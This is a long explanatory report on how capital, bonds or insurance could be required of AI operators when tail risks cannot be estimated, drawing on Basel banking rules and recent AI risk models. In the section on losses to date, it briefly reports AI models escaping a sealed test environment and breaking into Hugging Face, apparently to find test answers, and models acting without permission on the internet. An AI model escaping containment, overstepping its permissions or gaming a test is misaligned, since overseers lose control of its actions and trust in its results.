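# Capital requirements for AI operators when tail risks cannot be estimated

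## Why AI operators might be required to hold money against harm

A capital requirement makes a company hold money, post collateral or buy insurance to cover harms it might cause. Bank regulators impose such rules so that losses from bad loans do not fall on depositors. Many governments similarly make drivers buy insurance so that people hurt in a crash can be compensated. Lawyers, economists and some AI researchers have proposed comparable rules for AI operators, meaning companies that develop or run AI systems and could have to pay for the harm those systems cause.

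A rule requiring AI operators to hold money against harm has to set an amount. A bank regulator can look at decades of defaults, and a motor insurer at millions of crashes. The AI harms that worry people most, such as someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, have never happened, so there are no past losses from which to calculate the amount.

### Expected and unexpected loss

Suppose an AI operator sells a customer-service system, and customers win about 200 claims a year over its mistakes, at $50,000 each. The operator loses $10 million in an average year, which is its expected loss. A prudent company treats this as a running cost and sets aside $10 million of its revenue to cover it. Money set aside for expected losses is called a reserve.

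Now suppose claims reach $60 million in a bad year. The reserve covers the first $10 million. The other $50 million is unexpected loss, and it comes out of capital, the owners' money in the business. If the operator has less than $50 million of capital, it becomes insolvent and some claimants go unpaid. A capital requirement sets the minimum amount of capital the operator must hold.

How bad a year should the minimum allow for? Regulators often answer with a quantile, the loss that a firm exceeds with only a stated probability. Imagine a thousand years of the operator's losses, ranked from cheapest to dearest. Only the ten worst years exceed the 99% quantile, and only the single worst year exceeds the 99.9% quantile. If those two figures are $40 million and $90 million, the operator needs $30 million of capital to meet the 99% standard and $80 million to meet the 99.9% standard, in both cases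 on top of its $10 million reserve. (Banking rules often reach the amount indirectly, through risk weights, percentages that scale each asset according to its riskiness.)

Nobody has a thousand years of loss records, so in practice a 99.9% quantile comes from a statistical model fitted to a shorter history. The quantile also doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Two operators can have the same 99.9% quantile of $90 million even if one would lose $100 million in its worst year and the other $100 billion.

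For a single rare disaster, a small change in probability can move the quantile from zero to the full loss. If an operator's only possible harm is a $100 billion catastrophe with a 1% chance each year, its 99.9% quantile is $100 billion. If the chance is one in 2,000, the quantile is zero, although the expected loss is still $50 million a year. With no catastrophes on record, it is hard to see how anyone could show that an AI operator's yearly risk is one in 2,000 rather than one in 500, yet a requirement set at this quantile would be zero in the first case and $100 billion in the second.

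### The judgment-proof problem

In 1986, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard argument for making a company hold money in advance instead of relying on victims to sue it afterwards. A firm is judgment-proof when it owns too little to pay the damages a court could award. Bankruptcy limits what such a firm can lose, so it has no financial reason to avoid harm beyond that limit.

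Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and a product with a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. The firm's is only $10 million, 1% of its assets, because a court cannot collect more than the firm owns. A safety measure that costs $50 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would cut society's expected loss by $500 million but the firm's by only $5 million. A firm that considers only its own finances will therefore skip the measure, even under very strict liability.

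Compulsory insurance gives the firm a stronger financial reason to adopt the safety measure. If the law makes the firm insure the full $100 billion, a premium that just matches the risk is $1 billion a year, or $500 million with the measure in place. Spending $50 million on the measure then saves the firm $500 million. In this example, however, a $1 billion premium would use up all the firm's assets, so it would have to raise money, cut the risk or withdraw the product. On Shavell's reasoning, withdrawal may be the right result, since a product that cannot earn enough to cover its expected harm may well do more damage than good. That inference weakens if the product also brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it, as many people expect AI to do.

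Requiring a firm to hold money against only part of the possible harm still gives it some incentive to prevent that harm. If the firm stands to lose $10 billion, halving a 1% risk saves it an expected $50 million, which is exactly what the safety measure costs, so the firm buys the measure if it has more than $10 billion at stake. A measure with the same effect that cost $400 million would still be worthwhile to society, but the firm would need $80 billion at stake before it agreed. The size of the requirement therefore affects how careful the operator is, as well as how much victims recover.

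The insurance version works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the measure. If it cannot, the premium stays the same either way, and the firm has even less reason to be careful than before because somebody else now pays. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's own efforts (monitoring, pricing each client's risk, refusing bad clients, leaving the client to bear part of each loss) outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover and so has an interest in the answer, though it did not fund the research.

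Google and Microsoft own far more than $1 billion, so the ceiling only starts to matter for them with much larger harms. Owners of a valuable company also have a reason for care beyond its current assets, because they stand to lose its future profits. However, victims cannot collect a developer's market value, which would probably collapse after a disaster the developer caused. Trout adds that the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the hope of a government bailout can lead even a firm that could pay for the harm to take too little care. A capital requirement does less to address these pressures, except to the extent that it makes a bailout less necessary.

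### Who holds the money

The money can take four forms, and they differ mainly in where it sits before anything goes wrong.

| Form | Who holds the money beforehand | Who pays after a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capital held | The operator | The operator's owners, until the capital runs out |
| Bond posted | A public body or trustee, or a bank or surety company that guarantees the sum | The deposit or the guarantor, who can then pursue the operator |
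| Insurance bought | An insurer, with reinsurers (insurers of insurers) behind it | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Assessment after the event | Nobody | Every operator in the scheme, each owing a share |

Capital is the part of a company's funding that it does not owe to anyone, and a developer may already have spent it on chips and data centres. After a disaster, those assets could be worth much less than the accounts showed, especially if a regulator had just ordered the model switched off. A financial assurance bond avoids this problem because the operator does not control the money, or the third party's promise to pay it. But the bond also ties up funds or borrowing capacity that the operator would rather use.

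Insurance costs only the premium, but an insurer must be willing to sell it. Companies that cannot find one sometimes set up a captive, an insurer owned by the single company it insures. Unless the captive passes risk on to outside reinsurers, the money stays inside the corporate group, and the arrangement does little for a victim whose claim exceeds what the group owns.

An assessment, which an industry's members pay after an accident, does not require them to set money aside in advance. US nuclear operators owe one under the Price-Anderson Act if the damage from an accident exceeds their insurance. But members can pay only if they are still solvent, and one AI catastrophe could easily cut the value of every AI developer at once.

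### Losses and cover to date

The largest known payout by an AI developer comes from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In July 2026 a federal judge approved its $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. A lawyer for the authors called it the largest known copyright recovery in history (AP, 2026). The settlement is nearly useless as evidence about tail risk, because the loss came from how Anthropic acquired its data and not from harm done by an AI system. An earlier ruling had found that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic was at fault for taking copies from pirate websites.

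CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, compares the Anthropic settlement with three smaller figures: a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake of its executives, and a $110 million defamation claim against Google over its AI search summaries. CSIS stresses that the amounts span six orders of magnitude. The list also mixes a fraud victim's loss with a claim that Google may never have to pay, so an actuary could not treat the four amounts as draws from one distribution.

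The incidents that look most like early tail events have cost little so far. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, while being tested with their safety guardrails off, had escaped a sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face asked for $100 million in computing to pay for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote about the incident. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that models had acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. These are useful warnings about how often systems misbehave, but they don't show what a serious case would cost.

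Available insurance is small even compared with the losses that have already occurred. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, a fifth of the Anthropic settlement. Anthropic is paying its settlement from its own funds, and both companies have reportedly looked at captive insurers. Specialist AI insurers mostly serve businesses that use AI, and they cover at most $25 million to $50 million per client. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's policy, said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build frontier models.

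Developers also use contracts to limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, and rival developers offer similar terms. Copyright claims are an exception, because the big developers promise to cover their customers for those. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, so the cap does not stop an injured third party from suing OpenAI. But because of the cap, a business facing a claim over a model's mistake can recover very little of the cost from the developer.

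### Why insurers are pulling back

Until recently, most business insurance covered AI unintentionally. The policies predated generative AI and did not mention it, so insurers handled a claim involving a chatbot like any other. Insurers call this silent cover. They collected no premium for it and now want to stop providing it. CSIS cites press reports from April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. The organisation that writes standard US policy wording has a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, which took effect in January 2026, and in July it confirmed that it was drafting another for AI agents. One insurer, W. R. Berkley, proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder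 could lose cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was used.

Insurers that win approval for an AI exclusion may not use it. AIG obtained approval but says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Still, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, found exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies in November, and most clients had not checked theirs. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusion regimes and found that insurers are sorting AI risks more than abandoning them. Some openly cover drops in a model's accuracy, or its fabrications, while others exclude AI altogether. The study relies on insurers' public statements, so it may overstate what they would pay.

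Behind the retreat is a standard checklist. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, listed nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can take on a type of risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. It found outright failure on three, serious strain on five and a clean pass on one. Two of the failures are:

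- **Maximum possible loss.** Insurers need some bound on the worst case, and they need losses to be roughly independent, so that premiums from lucky clients pay for unlucky ones. Thousands of unrelated companies now run the same few models, and a single defect could produce claims from all of them together. This is accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes losses on many policies at once. Leung and colleagues regard it as the one truly new problem for insurers in their whole catalogue.
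- **Information asymmetry.** The client knows which model it runs, for what, and how carefully. The insurer mostly does not. It cannot reward care with a lower premium, and the clients keenest to buy may be the ones with the most to hide.

CSIS describes the remaining failure inconsistently, as loss frequency in its summary and as average loss in its detailed discussion. Which one is right hardly matters for a capital requirement, because estimating either one requires a history of claims that generative AI does not have.

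Several of these obstacles also apply to a capital requirement. Whoever sets the amount, whether an insurer or a regulator, has to guess at the worst case and at how careful the operator is. If a law required frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable models) to insure themselves for $10 billion tomorrow, they would probably find nobody willing to sell them the policy.

### What the law requires

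No US federal or EU law in force in December 2026 requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to show that it could pay for the harm it causes. Such duties do exist for particular machines. For example, California's vehicle code requires companies that test driverless cars to prove they have $5 million available through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims get compensation, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, but these go to public authorities, not to the people harmed.

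Three bills on frontier AI have been proposed in the US Congress, and none has become law. The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, introduced in July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*), relies on inspection and disclosure. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which Rep. Sara Jacobs's office announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), is now a discussion draft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three and mentions no duty in any of them to insure, post a bond or hold capital.

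Most other activity in Washington concerns the right to sue. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

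*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, goes furthest on liability. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning liable without proof of fault or defect. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over twelve months. All the frontier developers behind a model would be jointly liable, and contracts that shift the cost onto smaller firms would be void.

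The key provisions that the Institute lists do not include a duty to hold money. This is odd, because the Institute argues for the bill on the grounds that a single failure could do damage that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". Shavell's argument applies directly. The bill's property-damage threshold is $1 billion, which is everything the firm in the earlier example owns, so a firm of that size would face the new liability only for damage at about the level where it could no longer pay. Joint liability helps when a richer developer is also liable for the same model. Otherwise the bill strengthens the victims' claim without increasing the amount they can collect.

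The Trump administration also favours liability, as a substitute for new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak. There are few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent does damage, or on how much care a developer owes. This uncertainty also affects bonds and insurance. A liability policy pays only when the law holds the policyholder responsible, so a developer's $10 billion policy would be worth little to victims if a court blamed the user.

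## Estimating the tail and holding capital against it

If a legislature required AI operators to hold capital, the law's drafters would probably start from banking rules. Since 1988, those rules have linked the capital a bank must hold to the riskiness of its loans.

The best argument for linking capital requirements to estimates of tail risk is that it gives operators another financial reason to make their systems safer. Capital costs a company more than borrowed money, because owners take the first losses and want a higher return for doing so. Suppose an operator's owners expect 12% a year and its lenders 5%. Funding $10 billion with capital instead of debt costs an extra $700 million a year. (Economists dispute how big this gap is in practice, since extra capital also makes a company safer to invest in.) If a safety measure costing $50 million a year lowers the requirement to $5 billion,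 the operator saves $350 million a year in funding costs, so it buys the measure. If every operator must hold $10 billion regardless, the measure doesn't reduce those costs. The operator would still have its own $10 billion to lose, but it would have no financial reason to show a regulator that its system had become safer.

A flat capital requirement can also push business towards risk. A bank could lend $100 million to a solid manufacturer at 5% interest or to a struggling airline at 8%. If both loans require the same capital, the airline loan earns the bank's owners more in every year that the airline survives. Similarly, an AI operator that monitors its users and blocks dangerous requests pays for that work, but a flat requirement doesn't lower its required capital in return.

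### Basel I and fixed weights

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank regulators, agreed on its first international capital standard, now called Basel I, in 1988. It gave loans to the governments of rich countries a risk weight of 0%, loans to those countries' banks 20%, home mortgages 50% and loans to ordinary companies 100%. A bank's capital had to equal at least 8% of the weighted total. A $100 million mortgage book counted as $50 million, so the bank needed $4 million of capital. Lending the same sum to companies required $8 million, and lending it to the US government required none.

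The Committee chose these weights by broad judgment rather than calculating them from a model of losses. The charge varied between categories but not within them, so the bank had to hold $8 million of capital for the manufacturer and the same amount for the airline.

### The Basel II formula

Basel II, finished in 2004, let a bank with its supervisor's approval put its own estimates of each borrower's risk into a formula that the Basel Committee supplied. The Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) traces the formula to Robert Merton's 1974 idea that a company defaults when the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Oldrich Vasicek extended this to a portfolio by making each borrower's fortunes depend on the state of the economy, which all borrowers share, and on the borrower's own luck. Michael Gordy then showed that, in essence, only a model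 with a single shared factor lets a regulator set the capital for one loan without looking at the rest of the bank's loans.

To find the capital for a loan, the bank assumes that the economy has its worst year in a thousand, works out how likely the borrower is to default in such a year, and multiplies by the share of the loan it would lose. It then subtracts the expected loss, which its reserves or revenue should already cover:

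K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × A

The symbols are easiest to follow with an example, a loan to a large company that has a 1% chance of default.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Probability of default within a year, in normal conditions | 1% | The bank's own records of defaults |
| LGD | Loss given default: the share of the loan the bank does not recover, in a downturn | 45% | The bank in the advanced version, the regulator in the simpler one |
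| R | Correlation: how closely the borrower's fortunes follow the economy | 19.3% | The regulator's formula, fitted to default records from the G10 countries |
| 0.999 | The chance that a year's losses stay within reserves plus capital | 99.9% | The regulator's choice |
| G | The inverse of the standard bell curve: turns a probability into a distance from the average | G(0.01) = −2.33, G(0.999) = 3.09 | An assumption that luck and the economy follow bell curves |
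| N | The reverse of G: turns a distance back into a probability | N(−1.08) = 14.0% | The same assumption |
| A | Maturity adjustment: raises the charge for longer loans | 1.26 at 2.5 years | The regulator's formula, derived partly from market prices |
| K | Capital as a share of the loan | 7.4% | The result |

For a large company, R is almost exactly 0.12 + 0.12 × e^(−50 × PD), so it falls from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the riskiest. A equals (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) ÷ (1 − 1.5 × b), where M is the loan's remaining life in years and b is (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)².

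With the example's numbers, the part inside N is −1.08, which corresponds to a probability of 14.0%. A borrower with a 1% chance of default in a normal year thus has a 14% chance in the one-in-a-thousand year. If the bank loses 45% of the loan on default, its expected loss in that year is 6.3% of what it lent. Subtracting the normal year's expected loss of 0.45% leaves 5.9%, and the maturity adjustment raises this to 7.4%, or $7.4 million on a $100 million loan. The same calculation gives $2.4 million for a borrower with a 0.1% chance of default and $12.0 million for one with a 5% chance, so the bank no longer holds the same capital against its loans to the manufacturer and the airline.

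Only the probability of default is estimated directly from the records of similar borrowers. The 14% is calculated from the bell curve, the correlation and the choice of 99.9%, rather than observed, and the result is sensitive to all of them. With a correlation of 12%, the example loan needs 3.6% capital before the maturity adjustment, and with 24% it needs 7.5%. The Basel Committee said it chose such a high confidence level partly to allow for possible errors in banks' estimates and in the model itself.

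Regulators added safeguards to the formula, partly because a bank that reports lower default probabilities gets a lower requirement. Under the Basel II rule text, published by the Bank for International Settlements, the new requirement could not fall below 95% of an amount calculated under the 1988 rules in the first year, 90% in the second and 80% in the third. Later reforms added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. The details are still in dispute. In March 2026 US regulators published what the law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) calls their second full attempt to adopt the international package of 2017.

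### Value at risk and Solvency II

Bankers call a quantile of losses the value at risk. In 1996 the Committee agreed to let banks use their own models to calculate it for the shares, bonds and currencies they trade, as the loss over ten trading days that they would exceed only 1% of the time. One common method is to calculate what today's holdings would have lost on each of the past 500 trading days. If the fifth-worst loss is $10 million, that is the one-day 99% value at risk. Multiplying by the square root of ten gives about $32 million for ten days, and the regulator's safety multiplier of at least three brings the requirement to about $95 million or more.

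The method works acceptably for ordinary bad days because 500 days contain several of them. It did much worse in 2007 and 2008, when losses far exceeded many banks' estimates. The Committee has since replaced the quantile in its trading rules with expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond a quantile.

The EU's Solvency II regime has imposed a similar rule on insurers since 2016. They must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, a 99.5% target, calculated with a standard formula or an approved internal model. An EU insurer that covered an AI developer would have to include that policy in the calculation, so making developers buy insurance would not remove the need to estimate the tail. For a single large risk, the choice of target matters as much as the probability. A one-in-500 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss requires $100 billion of capital at 99.9%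 and none at 99.5%.

### A reserve on token revenue

In July 2026 a former investment-bank trader who now researches explainable AI proposed a bank-style rule for frontier developers. Each would hold in reserve a percentage of its token revenue, which is what customers pay for the text and other output its models process. Tokens are the fragments of words that developers bill by. The percentage would depend on how capable the model is and how well outsiders can check it.

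| Tier | Kind of system | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialised, with formal proofs covering more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| 2 | General frontier model that has passed standard tests and outside attempts to make it misbehave | 5–10% |
| 3 | Highly capable and autonomous, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

The author calls the figures illustrative and does not base them on a loss estimate, but they would still give developers a reason to pass the tests. A developer with $10 billion of token revenue would hold at least $2 billion if it were in the third tier and at most $1 billion if it were in the second, so passing would free at least $1 billion. The author also expects investors to mark down a company that faces a rising reserve, so safety would affect its share price before any accident.

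But revenue is a weak measure of possible harm. A developer that gives its model away has no token revenue and would owe nothing, even though it could never recall the model. A small company selling a dangerous biology tool to a few customers would owe very little. Basel II's simplest option for operational risk, the risk of loss from failed systems, staff errors or fraud, similarly required banks to hold capital equal to 15% of gross income. That charge had the same defect, but regulators could at least compare it with the many operational losses that large banks had recorded.

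One reader objected that bank capital covers financial losses, whereas the people most worried about AI fear extinction. The author agreed that the non-financial risks matter more, but replied that money is what policymakers can control. This is a reasonable argument for an incentive, but it doesn't help in choosing between 20% and 35%.

### What AI risk models produce

A better-founded percentage would need estimates of how likely various harms are and how much they would cost. Researchers have been trying to produce these estimates, and most of the detailed work dates from 2025 and 2026.

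Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrowed a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Nuclear engineers can multiply the known failure rates of pumps and valves along a sequence of events that ends in a damaged reactor. AI systems have no such list of parts, so assessors work through a catalogue of a system's abilities, knowledge, connections and possible effects, and write scenarios in which each could lead to harm. They break a scenario into steps, such as the chances that a dangerous ability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse succeeds. They then place the result in one of several likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and in one of six severity bands, which run from $10 million to $400 trillion or more. A table turns the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

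This procedure usefully forces assessors to write down their assumptions, but a regulator could not convert the risk levels into capital. Level 7, for example, covers both a one-in-ten chance of $7 billion of damage and a one-in-a-million chance of $400 trillion. The dollar figure for the fourth damage band also looks like a mistake. The band starts at 40,000 deaths or $40 billion, whereas the first three and the fifth all work out at $10 million per death. At that rate the fourth should start at $400 billion, so a capital requirement based on the published figure would be a tenth of what it should be.

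Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) come closer to a dollar amount in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using the general method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The most detailed example is ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) aimed at small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, they assume 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives $102 million of damage a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, from breaking in (60%) to locking the files (80%).

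To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues took hacking tasks from two public benchmarks and asked how each quantity would change if criminals had a system that could complete them. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five expert characters, which also answered for ransomware as a comparison. A simulation then combined the answers. With the language model's answers and the best AI of autumn 2025, the most likely cost of the ransomware scenario was $103 million a year, with a 5% chance that it was below $9 million and a 5% chance that it was above $1.7 billion. For AI that could complete every benchmark task, the most likely cost was $196 million, with a 5% chance that it was above $2.9 billion. The human experts predicted much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times larger.

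The $1.7 billion reflects uncertainty about expected annual harm. It is not the cost of a one-in-twenty bad year, which is the sort of number a capital rule needs, because the simulation does not show how far a single year might depart from the average. At best, the result could help to set a reserve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that damage per attack probably includes rare, enormous cases that experts find hard to allow for, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

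A regulator would also have trouble using these totals because they are worldwide and the models don't divide them among developers. The models also assume that criminals have full access to the AI's abilities, on the grounds that determined users could still get past safeguards. A developer that greatly improved its safeguards would therefore see no change in the estimate. A charge based on that estimate would not fall when a developer became safer, which is the reason to base a charge on risk. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for how easily attackers can get access.

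*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) multiplies expected harm by a similar factor, based on how a developer releases its model. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and releasing the model's weights (the files that anyone needs to run or alter it) can count as more. This is the nearest thing to a risk weight in the AI literature, and it would reward a developer for keeping control of its model. But the values are the researchers' illustrative assumptions, and the harm estimate they multiply is also uncertain. For global cybercrime damage, they use an outside estimate of $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

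Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, instead use Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that show how one factor changes the odds of another. Their network can include defences as well as attacks, and it is meant to give the probability that harm crosses a set threshold. A capital rule needs that kind of estimate, though the probabilities in the network would still come largely from expert opinion.

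So far, these models don't reliably rank practices by risk. In two of the nine cyberattack scenarios, the language model's answers implied that giving attackers AI would reduce the harm. In the ransomware scenario, its estimates sometimes fell as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues partly attribute this to the way the language model narrowed its ranges. A regulator using those estimates could charge a developer less for a more dangerous model. A reliable ranking, though, would arguably be enough to set relative charges. If several imperfect models agreed that one practice was riskier than another, the riskier one could carry the higher charge even if nobody trusted the dollar totals. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on a workshop of 22 experts, makes a similar point about choosing between safety measures.

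### The formula's inputs for an AI operator

The Basel II formula shows which numbers a true risk-based charge would need, and each has a rough AI counterpart.

The counterpart of **probability of default** is the chance that, within a year, an operator's system causes harm the operator must pay for. An operator can count its claims for everyday mistakes, and in a few years an industry body could pool those counts, but there are no catastrophe claims to count. The chance also depends on whether a court would blame the developer or the user, which is unsettled.

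**Exposure.** The bank multiplies K, a share of the loan, by the amount the borrower is likely to owe at default. The loan contract makes that amount fairly easy to estimate. No contract limits the losses an AI system could cause strangers. A legislature could supply a figure by capping liability, as the US has done for nuclear accidents, but the cap would be a political decision and a poor measure of the possible harm.

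**Loss given default** becomes the severity of an incident after backups, emergency patches and switching off the model have limited the damage. Severity figures are poor even for ransomware, a common crime with many victims. When Murray and colleagues compared estimates of the average ransom payment, one security firm's was about four times another's.

Banking regulators estimated the correlation between defaults from many years of data in many countries. The AI counterpart is how likely harms are to occur together. The formula is meant for a bank with many small loans, where one borrower's bad luck cancels another's good luck. It doesn't suit a frontier developer, because a flaw in the developer's model reaches every customer, which is the accumulation risk that worries insurers.

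*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, separates ordinary claims from a failure of the model itself. Suppose a developer has 10,000 business customers whose ordinary claims average $1,000 each per year, or $10 million in total. Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of a model-wide failure that costs each customer $100,000. Each type of loss adds $10 million to the expected yearly total, but ordinary claims will stay near that amount almost every year, while the model-wide failure costs $1 billion in the year it happens.

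Raising the correlation in the Basel formula towards 100% shows how capital behaves when harms come all at once. At a correlation of 99%, a 1% yearly chance of failure means losing practically the whole exposure in the one-in-a-thousand year. Halving that chance to 0.5% changes almost nothing, so the operator gets almost no discount for removing half the risk. At a chance of one in 2,000, the loss drops to under 2% of the exposure. This is the same sudden drop as in the $100 billion example, and the incentive argument for risk-sensitive capital mostly fails for such harms. A charge that followed expected loss, as an insurance premium does, would still fall when the operator halved the chance of failure.

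**Confidence level.** A regulator can simply choose this, as the Basel Committee did.

A loan's maturity is the time until it must be repaid. The counterpart for AI is how long a model stays in use and how much its risk changes over that time. A developer can retire a model that it runs on its own computers, but copies of released weights may circulate indefinitely. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models treat attackers and defenders as fixed at one moment, so an estimate can go out of date within months.

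A regulator could require AI operators, too, to assume that their losses follow a bell curve. That assumption suits quantities that vary modestly around an average. Murray and colleagues expect AI-enabled damage to include rare losses vastly larger than the usual ones, which a bell curve would underestimate.

The formula also omits harms that nobody has listed. A bank knows the borrower and amount of every loan it holds, but an AI assessment covers only the scenarios its assessors thought of. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods therefore give something closer to a lower bound on risk. They add that most models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. When the inputs rise together, the worst outcomes are larger and more likely than such a model predicts.

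A regulator who wanted a risk-based charge for catastrophic harm in 2026 could not estimate the inputs to the Basel II formula. Much as the Basel Committee did in 1988, the regulator would have to pick a few features that outsiders can check, such as whether the developer has released the model's weights, and assign each a risk weight by judgment. The 50% risk weight for mortgages was also a judgment, but regulators had decades of mortgage defaults to check it against.

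## Setting the amount by fixed rule or worst-case scenario

A regulator who would otherwise have to assign AI risk weights by judgment could instead fix the amount of capital directly. The regulator could set a flat sum or percentage for every operator, or describe a disaster and require each operator to hold enough to pay for it. Neither method requires deciding whether an operator's yearly risk is one in 500 or one in 2,000.

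A supervisor can check that an operator holds a fixed amount, such as $10 billion, by looking at an account or an insurance policy. The operator cannot lower the requirement by submitting an optimistic model, because the rule does not use one. If experts later find that they underestimated the risk tenfold, the operator still holds the $10 billion, whereas a requirement based on their estimate might have been zero.

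### Haldane's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech about banks written at the Bank of England, where Haldane was responsible for financial stability. It compares a bank regulator to someone trying to catch a frisbee. A physicist could work out the catch from wind speed, rotation and gravity, but a dog just runs so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, and it usually catches it.

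Their argument depends on the difference between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. A detailed rule that responds to every fact does best under risk, but under uncertainty a detailed model tends to fit random patterns in its data and then predict badly. One study they cite compared investors who split their money equally between assets with investors who calculated the best mix from past returns. The calculation needed more than 3,000 months of data, about 250 years, to do better than the equal split. Bank credit models typically had 20 to 30 years of data, and a large bank's models could contain several million estimated numbers.

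Haldane and Madouros then tested the idea on about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis that followed, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks' risk-weighted capital ratios had not differed significantly from those of the survivors. The failed banks' leverage ratios, which divide capital by total exposure without adjusting for risk, had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

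The result reversed in a sample of about 8,500 mostly small US banks, of which 442 failed. In that sample, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. The speech offers two explanations. Small banks hold simpler assets, so risk weights may measure the risk of those assets better. Alternatively, US banks already had to meet a leverage ratio, so some may have sought riskier assets because the ratio does not account for risk.

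To judge between the two explanations, Haldane and Madouros tested whether a complex model predicts failures better than a simple one even among simple banks. They predicted small-bank failures with a five-indicator model, and also with each indicator alone. When they fitted the models to only 100 banks, the five-indicator model did worse than assuming that every bank had the average failure rate. Even with 1,000 banks, it did worse than a single measure of liquid assets. This is evidence against the first explanation, because the complex model did not predict better even where the risks should have been easier to measure. It doesn't show directly that the small banks had taken more risk because of the leverage rule.

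Kwak (2012), a legal scholar, agreed with the speech and thought that elaborate models mostly gave regulators a false sense of control. The Basel Committee was less convinced. In 2013 it published a discussion paper on how much risk sensitivity to give up for simplicity, and it eventually kept the risk weights, with a leverage ratio as a backstop.

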